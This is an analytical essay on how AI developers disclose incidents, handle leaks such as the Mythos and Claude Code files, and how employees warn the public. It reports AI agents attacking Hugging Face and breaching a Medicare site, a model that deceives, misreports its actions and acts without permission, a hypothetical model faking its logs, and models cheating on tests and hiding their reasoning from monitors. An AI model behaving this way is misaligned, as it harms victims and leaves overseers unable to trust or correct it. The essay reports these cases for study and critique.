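Psychologists call disclosing damaging information about yourself before others do "stealing thunder". *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle, 1993) tested the tactic on students acting as jurors. One group followed a trial without a damaging piece of evidence, a second heard the evidence from the opposing side, and a third heard it first from the side it hurt. The evidence did less damage in the third group than in the second, apparently because jurors found the side more credible when it had volunteered the evidence.

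In *Stealing thunder* (2005), Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen had participants read about an organisation's crisis that either the organisation or somebody else had revealed. Participants rated the organisation as more credible when it revealed the crisis itself, and those who found it more credible also thought the crisis less severe. In *Softening the Blow* (2014), Fennis and Stroebe ran three experiments with consumers and found that self-disclosure also affected which products people chose. It helped companies with a poor reputation more than those with a good one.

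These effects are differences in average ratings or choices between groups, usually measured soon after people read a single account. They are good evidence that it matters who speaks first, but they can't be used to predict how many customers a company will lose or whether new laws will follow. Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003), in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, found that the advantage of speaking first disappeared when the opposing lawyer pointed out the tactic to jurors.

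That last result is a bad sign for AI developers, because critics already accuse them of using frightening announcements as marketing. The research is also hard to apply for other reasons. The experiments mostly concern one crisis at an organisation, whereas OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity by the October hearing, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Repeated disclosures may look more like a pattern of failures than like honesty. Students rating an unfamiliar company are also in a different position from victims who have a portal to repair. Albanese was mainly concerned with how long his government had gone without a warning.

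OpenAI wasn't really the first to disclose its two best-known incidents either. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew of its own part in it, and Albanese announced the Medicare breach. OpenAI came closest to speaking first on 21 July, when it quickly admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The reaction to that admission can't show whether speaking first helped, because nobody knows how people would have reacted if Hugging Face had identified the culprit.

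### Does full reporting punish the candid firm?

The experiments also don't test saying nothing, the option that most tempts a company. They compare bad news from the company with the same news from somebody else, so the news always comes out, whereas a company that says nothing may never be caught.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, expects a harm of *S* to its business if it reports an incident, a larger harm of *L* if somebody else does, and none if the incident stays secret. If the probability of exposure is *p*, silence costs it *pL* on average. Reporting is cheaper only when

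*p* > *S* ÷ *L*

If *S* is 60 and *L* is 100, Larkfield does better by reporting only if the chance of exposure is above 60%. Suppose a law adds a penalty of 100 for concealing an incident that later comes to light. Larkfield then loses 200 if it stays silent and the incident comes to light, so it does better by reporting whenever the chance of exposure is above 30%.

The Medicare case supports the objection. According to Information Age, Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might not have been discovered without OpenAI's email. OpenAI searched billions of old runs and then told the victim, though it did so badly, and this led to a taskforce, an inquiry and weeks of hostile coverage. If it had never searched, it might have avoided all of this and had no need to apologise.

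Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the committee on the same day that the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar breach of Australian government websites. Its agents may have behaved better there, its tests may have given them fewer chances to misbehave, or its search may have been less thorough. Outsiders can't easily judge how much credit a company deserves for such a result, because they can't tell whether it has no incidents to report or is not reporting them.

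Even so, a developer that keeps an incident quiet risks having it exposed. OpenAI kept quiet about the German wiki, and Reuters found out. Google confirmed its May incident only after a press report. We can't tell from these cases how often silence fails, because the table leaves out incidents that stayed secret. An attack on another company's computers, like the one on Hugging Face that about 700 agents joined, is probably more likely to be exposed than a mistake that stays inside one office.

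Much of the Australian anger was also about the delay and the inbox, which OpenAI could easily have avoided. If it had telephoned on 12 August, Albanese would still have had to explain an intrusion, but he couldn't have complained that OpenAI had withheld the news for four weeks. Critics who want more disclosure could help by judging the intrusion separately from how it was reported, and by saving their harshest criticism for late or misleading reports.

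A legal duty to report incidents would do more to protect companies that disclose them, because their rivals would have to disclose too. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure, which would set "clear expectations". A company that has already been hurt by disclosing incidents has an obvious interest in making its competitors disclose theirs, but that doesn't make the proposal wrong. The law would also have to require companies to look for incidents, since a company that doesn't look may have none to report. Until such a law exists, developers could publish how many runs they reviewed, over what period and how they searched. Readers could then see that a company that found 20 incidents in a billion runs may be more careful than one that found none in a thousand.

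### A virologist reads the reports

Angela Rasmussen is a virologist, and outside bodies regulate what laboratories in her field may do. *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* (Rasmussen, 2026) retells the AI companies' disclosures as a series of leaks from virus laboratories. "Lab 1", evidently OpenAI, lets a new virus infect a competitor and later the government of Australia. "Lab 2", evidently Anthropic, isn't sure how many viruses it has leaked or where they went. Labs 3 and 4 then announce leaks too. After each instalment, an imaginary member of the public asks, with growing alarm, why nobody outside the laboratories is in charge.

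Rasmussen complains that the companies treat disclosure as if it were a safety measure. "All of this is supposed to reassure the public," she writes, while the leaks continue. In her own field, virology, she notes that scientists must follow institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules before they start work, and they aren't allowed to take catastrophic risks and just report them frankly afterwards. She is also airing a grievance, since virologists have been told for years that they can't be trusted to regulate themselves.

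Rasmussen's satire is unfair in places. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI did not just confess. It also shut down the models involved, withdrew the test and cut its research systems' access to the internet. OpenAI could also stop these agents by ending their runs, whereas a leaked virus can keep spreading after the laboratory closes. In another respect the satire is too generous, because it has every laboratory come forward voluntarily, and Google confirmed its incident only after the press had reported it.

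But her main point still holds despite these corrections. When a laboratory reports a leak to a regulator, the regulator can inspect the repairs and keep the building closed until it is satisfied. OpenAI decided for itself that its hacking tests were safe to resume on 7 July, and the agents were on the internet again a day later. After the attack it made much larger changes, but it excluded them from the outside investigation, so the public's main evidence that the changes work is OpenAI's own report.

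## When unpublished information leaks

A developer that withholds information about a model or an incident may not control when that information becomes public. An employee can leave a file where anyone can find it, an insider can give a document to a reporter, or a reporter can piece the story together from conversations. The company then has a few hours to respond to an account it did not write, and readers have to decide how much of that account to believe.

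### What readers can check

When a technical mistake exposes a company's original files, outsiders can save copies, compare them and read the company's own wording. They can't always tell whether a file is a finished text or a draft the company had already abandoned.

When an insider leaks a document to the press, the reporter may see all of it, but readers usually see only extracts. Readers can check whether the company disputes the extracts and sometimes compare them with a later official version. In 2026, for example, Reuters quoted an unpublished version of Anthropic's share prospectus, and the company later filed a version publicly. Leakers also choose which documents to pass on, so they may leave out any that would weaken their case.

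A reporter without a document can reconstruct events from people who know about them. Readers can then judge the account only by the reporter's description of those people, such as how many there are, whether they saw the events themselves and whether any gave their names. Readers can check little about a rumour except where it began. News sites that only repeat another site's report add no evidence to it.

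Some apparent leaks are planned publicity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) was labeled "Exclusive", but the reporter wrote that OpenAI had "told Axios first", and OpenAI published its own announcement the same day.

### The Mythos leak

Anthropic first warned the public about Claude Mythos by accident. The company stores and publishes its website's text and images through a content management system, which made every upload public unless someone marked it private. Staff had apparently forgotten to mark some files, so anyone with the technical knowledge could retrieve them without a password.

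Fortune magazine broke the story on the evening of 26 March in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026). Two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, had separately found the documents. Fortune asked Pauwels to assess the material, and he found close to 3,000 files that Anthropic had never published on its site. One was a draft announcement of a new model, and its headings and publication date suggested that it was part of a planned launch. Fortune told Anthropic about the exposed files before publishing the story, and the company closed off access.

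Many of the files were old images, banners and logos. Others were more private, including a document about a retreat at an English manor house for the heads of European companies, and an image whose title described an employee's parental leave. Anthropic blamed "human error" and called the files "early drafts of content considered for publication". It said they did not involve customer data or its core systems, according to *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026).

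Anthropic also confirmed that it was testing a new model with selected customers, which showed that the leak was genuine. At least one outsider had investigated the website to find out (iter.ca's *How the Claude Mythos leak happened*). But the company did not confirm everything in the draft, and its wording had changed again by the official announcement 12 days later. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes two versions of the draft, identical except for the model's name.

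| | Leaked drafts | Statement of 26 March | Announcement of 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | "Mythos" in one version, "Capybara" in the other | None given | Claude Mythos Preview |
| General ability | "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed" | "the most capable we've built to date" | Highest scores of any model so far on several coding tests |
| Hacking ability | "currently far ahead of any other AI model" | "meaningful advances" | Better than all but the most skilled people, with repaired flaws as examples |
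| Access | A few early users, then gradually more | "a small group of early access customers" | About 50 organisations, with no plan for general availability |
| Reasons for limiting access | Risk of cyberattacks, and the high cost of running the model | "the strength of its capabilities" | Safeguards not yet good enough |

The April version was easier to check because outsiders could look up a repaired flaw in OpenBSD. By contrast, Anthropic could not have known that its model was far ahead of *any* other, because it could not test its rivals' unreleased models. OpenAI had reportedly finished pretraining a new model at the time.

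The drafts also include a reason for the slow release that Anthropic left out in April. The company described the model as "very expensive for us to serve" and wanted to make it much more efficient before any general release. This supports critics who suspected that Anthropic lacked the capacity to sell Mythos widely. It doesn't show that the safety reason was false, since the drafts included that reason too. The drafts also don't show what managers believed in private, because Anthropic wrote them for the public.

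The leak changed the order in which Anthropic wanted people to find out. For 12 days, both attackers and defenders could read that a wave of AI-driven attacks was coming, but most defenders had no access to the model or the evidence. Cybersecurity shares also fell.

Some accounts also made the leak sound more serious than it was. The Decoder wrote of nearly 3,000 "internal documents", but these were mostly logos and banners. OECD's *Anthropic AI Model Leak Triggers Cybersecurity Risks and Stock Market Fallout*, a software-generated summary in an incident database, says the leak "led to real-world misuse attempts by hacking groups". However, the same entry classifies the leak as a hazard because no harm had occurred, and the leaked draft gave nobody access to the model. Nolan had mentioned hackers who misused earlier versions of Claude, so the software may have wrongly attributed that misuse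 to the leak.

### Claude Code, five days later

On 31 March Anthropic accidentally leaked information more useful to its competitors, the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company uploaded about 500,000 lines of original code, in some 1,900 files, along with a new release on a platform where developers share software. Someone pointed out the leak on X.

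The files contained the code for the "harness", the software around a Claude model that gives it tools, instructions and limits. They did not include the weights of any Claude model. A competitor could study the code to improve its own product, and Paz thought skilled attackers might learn something about how to get round safeguards.

Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". It promised measures to prevent another one, although a similar mistake had exposed an early version of Claude Code in February 2025. Paz suggested that somebody had bypassed the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied this, and the magazine added the denial to its article. If nobody bypassed the safeguards, the safeguards themselves failed to stop the release of half a million lines of code.

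Paz also found signs in the code that Anthropic was preparing to launch a model called Capybara. This was good evidence for the earlier leak because it came from a different set of files. He predicted that there would be a "fast" and a "slow" version, but he only inferred this from the code.

Other technology companies have made similar mistakes. In 2018 Apple exposed the names of new iPhones in a file on its website hours before launching them. Nolan notes that AI coding tools probably make such files easier to find, because they can search a large collection and spot patterns in file names that a person would miss.

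### A scoop about GPT-6.1 Astra

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the newspaper that the model had fallen short in tests of whether it followed people's intentions. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported its own actions, and continued tasks without asking permission, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

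Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that Jain said the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI had to balance this persistence against the risk that the model would do something unauthorised. She said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its actions.

A statement from a named executive is much stronger evidence than an anonymous tip, since OpenAI could not easily disown what its own safety chief had said. But readers still couldn't judge how badly the model had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* pointed out that the Journal did not identify the two safety evaluations in which the model got worse.

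It is also unclear whether anyone leaked the decision. OpenAI may have given the Journal the story, or Jain may have agreed to talk after the newspaper found out. The timing fits either explanation, because OpenAI was holding its developer conference the next day and would have had to explain the missing model.

OpenAI did not immediately answer Reuters, so other outlets had to rely on the Journal's account. Some wrote in their headlines that the company had "scrapped" the release and others that it had "paused" it, which would mean different things to a customer. Readers could also easily connect the decision with the agent that had bypassed its internet restrictions on 20 September, although OpenAI had said that GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model involved.

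### The Q* rumour

In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, and he returned within days. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two people familiar with the matter, who said that staff researchers had written to the board before his removal. The researchers had reportedly warned of a discovery that could threaten humanity. The discovery involved a project called Q*, pronounced "Q star".

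Reuters had not seen the letter, and the researchers who wrote it did not immediately reply to questions, according to the version of the story in the South China Morning Post. By the next morning, Hetzner (2023) had repeated the story in Fortune with proper attribution but no new source.

The Verge then found a source who said the board had never received such a letter. The Information reported on the breakthrough but not on the letter, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"*. The breakthrough, Q*, could solve simple mathematical problems. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the researchers' concerns had prompted Altman's removal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, wrote that the board had not been trying to slow down OpenAI's work.

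The project was therefore real, but the letter was in dispute and its connection to the firing looked doubtful. The most alarming claim, that there was a threat to humanity, came from two unnamed people describing a letter the reporters had not read. Altman avoided questions about Q* without denying that it existed, so speculation continued.

### The arithmetic of secrecy

Suppose a secret has the same chance *p* of leaking each month, and what happens in one month doesn't affect the next. The chance that it stays secret for *n* months is then

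(1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Monthly chance of a leak | Still secret after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 94% | 89% |
| 5% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 10% | 73% | 53% | 28% |

Even if a leak is unlikely in any given month, the risk accumulates, and the secret can still get out within a year. Larkfield, the invented developer, was better off reporting an incident only if the chance of exposure was above 60%. If the chance of a leak is 5% a month, the cumulative chance passes 60% after 18 months. The legal penalty for concealment lowered the threshold to 30%, which the cumulative chance passes after seven months.

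The monthly chance also depends on how many people know. If each of *N* insiders has an independent monthly chance *q* of leaking the secret, then

*p* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ

If *q* is 0.1%, the chance of a leak in a given month is about 5% with 50 insiders and 39% with 500. Companies usually tell more people as a launch approaches. If 50 people know about a model for six months, it has a 74% chance of staying secret. If the company then tells 450 more people, including outside partners and publicists, and waits another two months, the chance that the model stays secret for all eight months falls to 27%, with most of the risk coming from the last two.

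In April, Fortune (2026) reported on unauthorised access to Mythos itself and quoted an expert, Lindner, who said a breach "was bound to happen" as Anthropic added more users.

Nobody has a reliable value for *q*, but there has been one well-known attempt to estimate something similar. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, a paper in the journal PLOS ONE, wanted to test whether thousands of people could really have kept quiet about a faked moon landing. He gave each insider a yearly chance *r* of exposing the secret, by accident or on purpose. For a constant number of insiders, the chance of exposure within *t* years is

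1 − e^(−φ*t*), where φ = 1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ

Grimes estimated *r* from three real scandals. He assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out.

| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Lowest estimate of *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| Tuskegee, where US officials left men's syphilis untreated in order to study it | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
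| Misleading forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Using the lowest figure, he calculated that about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with less than a 5% chance of exposure. But the highest figure is 60 times larger. For an AI project that 1,000 people know about, the chance of a leak within a year is 0.4% using the lowest figure and about 20% using the highest, a range so wide that a company could hardly plan with it.

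In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), posted three days after publication, a reader of the journal pointed out that some of Grimes's curves went down over time, which would mean that a leaked secret could become secret again. Grimes had put a changing number of insiders into a formula that works only for a constant number. He fixed this in *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) by adding up the risk over time. His main results did not change because they assumed a constant number. An AI developer would need the corrected version because its number of insiders grows before a launch.

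Because φ can never exceed 1, the corrected formula still gives at most a 63% chance of exposure in the first year, even if a million people know the secret. Grimes kept this limit when he restated the model in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021). The limit makes little difference for a small conspiracy that lasts for decades, but it makes the model a poor guide to secrets that many people share for a few months.

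Another commenter, Martin Robbins, argued that nobody could extrapolate a general leak rate from three cases. Chris Bauch, who had edited the paper for the journal, replied that three estimates were better than none.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objected that Grimes had used only scandals that came to light, which would make *r* too high, since nobody can count the secrets that were never exposed. Hagen also objected that Grimes had counted an agency's entire staff, when far fewer people knew or could have found out, which would make *r* too low. Grimes acknowledged both problems and thought the true rate was probably higher than his estimate, but it is hard to be sure because the two errors bias the estimate in opposite directions.

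AI companies differ from these agencies in other ways. Snowden took enormous personal risks, whereas an AI researcher might talk to a friend at a rival company with little fear of prison. But employees who own shares have a financial reason to keep quiet. Leaks also aren't independent, because the same alarming test result may worry a whole team, and after one leak reporters look for more.

One wrong setting exposed thousands of Anthropic's files, and outsiders found them. The company's accidents had little to do with how many people were keeping a secret. Grimes's model includes accidental leaks by insiders but not discovery by outsiders. Companies may learn more by counting the systems that hold unpublished files and tracking how often a check finds one open to the public.

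A leak doesn't always defeat the purpose of secrecy. Hagen notes that many conspiracies need to stay hidden only until they succeed. Several partners already had Mythos Preview when the draft leaked, so defenders still got part of their head start.

### Preparing for a leak

A company can **write drafts as if strangers will read them**, leaving out any claim it couldn't defend that day and putting the evidence beside the warning. Anthropic's draft was close enough to its later announcement that the company didn't have to retract its main points. But readers saw no test scores to support the draft's claim that the model was far ahead of others.

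The habit of writing every document as if it will be published does harm if it spreads to internal safety work. An engineer who suspects that a model cheated in a test should say so plainly, but may choose vaguer words if every memo has to be fit to publish. It makes more sense to write announcements this way and to restrict who can open risk assessments. Staff can also keep unpublished announcements off the system that runs the public website until launch day.

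**Writing a statement in advance** saves time when a reporter calls about a leak. Larkfield could keep one ready for its unreleased model: "We are testing a new model with 12 outside organisations. It is better than our public models at finding software flaws. We have not decided when to release it, and we will publish our test results by 15 May." Someone has to update the numbers about once a week, or the company may confirm the leak with a statement that is no longer true. Reassurances are riskier to write in advance. The statement shouldn't say that a leak exposed no customer data, for example, because the company can't know that until its staff have checked the files.

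### The first day

If a reporter gives notice before publishing, the company should first block access to the files. It should also warn anyone the leak might hurt, such as an employee whose private details appear in the files or a software maker whose product has an unfixed flaw described there. It then has to decide how to respond.

*Confirming* the main facts ends the argument over whether a document is genuine and lets the company add context. Anthropic did this within hours in March. However, a confirmation also removes any doubt rivals may have had, and it can easily turn into an advertisement. When Anthropic admitted that it had left its files open, it also said that it had built its most capable model yet. A plainer statement would have explained which parts of the draft were out of date.

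*Correcting* an error works best when the company can be specific, as OpenAI was in saying that the agent of 20 September was not GPT-6.1 Astra. A vague complaint that a story contains "inaccuracies" gives readers nothing to check. Reporters may assume that everything the company didn't correct is true, so it should list what it has checked and what it hasn't. Corrections also reach fewer people than the original story, and sites that copied the error may never fix it.

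*Declining to comment* is right if an answer would reveal an unfixed flaw, or if the company doesn't yet know the facts. The company can say which reason applies and when it expects to say more. A short statement about what Q* could do might have calmed people, but it would also have told competitors about unpublished research.

Declining to comment also works only if the company does it consistently. If it denies false rumours and refuses to discuss true ones, reporters will soon treat "no comment" as confirmation. To keep its unreleased models secret, a company therefore has to decline to comment on false rumours too, even when a denial would spare it bad press.

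## When employees warn in public

Some employees reveal a danger deliberately. Suppose an engineer at Larkfield, the invented developer, finds that a new model faked its activity logs in 3 of 40 tests, and her manager cuts the result from the draft system card. She can complain inside the company, go to a regulator, talk to a reporter anonymously, sign a public letter, or resign and speak under her own name. The law protects her best if she complains internally or goes to a regulator, but the public is then least likely to learn what she found.

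### Raising the problem inside the company

SB 53 requires a large developer to give "covered employees" an anonymous way to report dangers internally. A covered employee is someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation, and show the reports to its officers and directors at least once a quarter. Late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The Larkfield engineer would qualify if she tests models for safety, but might not if she runs the computers and happened to see the logs.

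An employee who complains to investigators doesn't need to copy anything at this stage, because she can tell them where to find the logs. They can check nearly everything she says, but they work for the company she is complaining about.

Since 2024, OpenAI has had a published policy that offers staff an anonymous hotline for raising concerns and prohibits retaliation. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company keeps such a promise. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that almost nobody can prove that such a firing was retaliation.

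SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove for the employees it covers. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. But the report must concern a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act, and most child-safety complaints would concern neither.

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote on X that the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*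 (2026).

In their open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press and said they had followed the company's norms as they then stood. Wang admitted accidentally opening a sensitive email in an executive's account, which she could still read because the IT department had not removed her access. She said she reported it within minutes. OpenAI replied that an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described, and that it had not fired them for raising concerns (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that the company gave no more specific reason.

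Outsiders can't settle this dispute, and both sides may be partly right, since an employee can raise a valid concern and also break a rule about confidential information. The researchers asked OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would help the company too, because it could then cite the rule an employee had broken.

### Going to a regulator

SB 53 also protects covered employees who go to California's Attorney General or a federal authority. The employee must reasonably believe either that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Three sets of faked logs probably don't amount to such a danger. The Larkfield engineer would have a better case that her company broke the act if it published the shortened card, because the act prohibits materially misleading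 statements about catastrophic risk.

An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency, so the engineer would have some protection even if she weren't a covered employee. Neither law gives much protection to someone who reports a danger that is legal and falls short of a catastrophe.

The law is less clear about what evidence she may take with her. Federal trade secrets law lets a person give a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. This doesn't entitle her to copy everything she can open, and US courts have generally been more tolerant of workers who took only what they needed. She would be safest describing the records to a lawyer first, with file names and dates. An official with the power to demand documents can then get the originals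 from Larkfield, so a regulator is the outsider best able to check her story.

No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. In May 2025, Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) with sponsors from both parties. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report breaches of federal law, security weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. The last is important because it doesn't require the company to have broken any other law.

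According to Legisletter's unofficial summary of the Senate bill *S. 1792*, workers could take their warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own employer, and a worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back and receive double the lost pay. Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

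### Talking to a reporter

SB 53 doesn't list reporters among the people a covered employee may tell, and according to Legisletter's summary, the federal bill wouldn't protect conversations with them either. The trade secrets exception covers disclosures to officials and lawyers but not to the press. An employee who talks to a reporter therefore depends mainly on staying anonymous. California's constitution stops courts from holding reporters in contempt for refusing to name a source, but a company can still search its own records to find out who talked. In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what they were accused of leaking.

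The engineer would take less legal risk by describing what she saw than by handing over the logs. The reporter can confirm where she works and look for colleagues who saw the same thing. Readers can't do either. The details that would help them judge her account, such as her team and the date of the test, would also help Larkfield identify her.

### Signing a letter

In 2024, employees of AI companies used an open letter for the first time to demand the freedom to warn the public. OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused, putting at risk nearly $2 million of shares he had already earned. He had quit after "losing confidence" that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Sayidali and her colleagues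 write that the company backed down after press coverage, and that the law had offered Kokotajlo little protection.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement agreements and set up anonymous channels to boards, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish people for publishing confidential information about risks if the other channels had failed. Several current OpenAI employees signed anonymously because they feared retaliation (OODA Loop's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (2024)).

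SB 53 later granted some of this, including the anonymous internal channel, but not the right to publish confidential information.

"Pacing the Frontier" had over 1,100 signatures at its launch in 2026, and Korbak and his colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394. Signing was much safer this time, since Dario Amodei also signed and OpenAI helped with the wording. California also prohibits employers from controlling their workers' political activities, which might include petitioning the government. Because readers can count the signatures and check who signed, the letter is good evidence that concern is widespread, though poor evidence of how worried people are. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 1% could want the government to prepare, as could someone who puts it at 50%. The letter also disclosed nothing about any particular model.

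### Resigning and speaking

A person who resigns no longer has a job to lose, but they still have to keep the company's secrets and usually lose any shares that haven't vested. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly left within days of each other in February 2026. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September got far more attention, and his main post was viewed more than 125 million times.

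Coxon gave up shares by leaving Anthropic after four months, because employees there must stay six before their stock vests. He told Axios this in an interview that Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* summarises. The lost shares make a financial motive for his warning unlikely. He also knew Anthropic only briefly, having spent most of his three years in the field at OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he feared that it would as the race intensified.

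His claim about what AI researchers believe is easier to test than most because colleagues responded under their own names. Evan Hubinger confirmed that researchers earnestly believe AI could kill everyone, and he put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that current models don't threaten extinction and that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Samuel Marks, another senior safety researcher at Anthropic, also backed the warning in a personal capacity, according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026).

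Coxon's claim that executives tone down their fears in public has less support. He didn't name anyone, and some executives have been blunt. Amodei said in 2025 there was a one-in-four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

In 3½ years at OpenAI, David Robinson helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches. That autumn he published an essay in *The Atlantic* called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he objected most to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. He wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear plants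 or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one human error couldn't cause a disaster (People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*).

OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had done both that year, though mostly after something had gone wrong, which is the pattern Robinson criticised. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, he thought he should have stayed and fought for change but that the company moved too fast for this to work. Readers can compare his argument with the incidents OpenAI has disclosed. They can't check whether people inside the company are too rushed to be careful, though few people were better placed to know than Robinson.

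### The Axios report of 24 November 2026

Mills reported for Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said the models had improved so much at mathematics, science, hacking and AI research that controlling them during internal testing had become "difficult, if not impossible".

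The sources blamed two developments. The first was that as models become more capable, they get better at cheating in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and earns rewards for passing tests. This cheating can include getting past safety rules. The second was that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden the reasoning that researchers read to catch misbehaviour, or written a misleading "cover story" instead.

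Employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. It was also proposed that the companies keep their strongest models internal and give outsiders limited access through products for business, science and mathematics. According to Business Today, the researchers objected that internal testing and use are risky too. Some employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety or no longer understood how serious the risks were.

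The report contained no transcripts or measurements of the models' behaviour. Readers didn't learn how often or in which tests a model had hidden its reasoning, or what the staff had done to stop it. "Difficult, if not impossible" could describe a model that escaped its restrictions once in a thousand runs or one that did so routinely.

An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's recently introduced safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. To improve security, Anthropic had already delayed pretraining a recent model. In the replies Axios quoted, neither company denied that the models were hard to control.

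The first political responses came mostly from Democrats. Greg Casar called the story as important as the previous day's news about the chipmaker Nvidia and wanted to hear from the employees directly. Senator Brian Schatz, a sponsor of the whistleblower bill, called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the next year to act. Neera Tanden, a former adviser to President Biden, argued that companies shouldn't release technology they can't control, and the activist Melanie D'Arrigo wanted them to "pull the plug", according to IBTimes UK. Tanden's demand didn't quite fit the story, which was about unreleased models.

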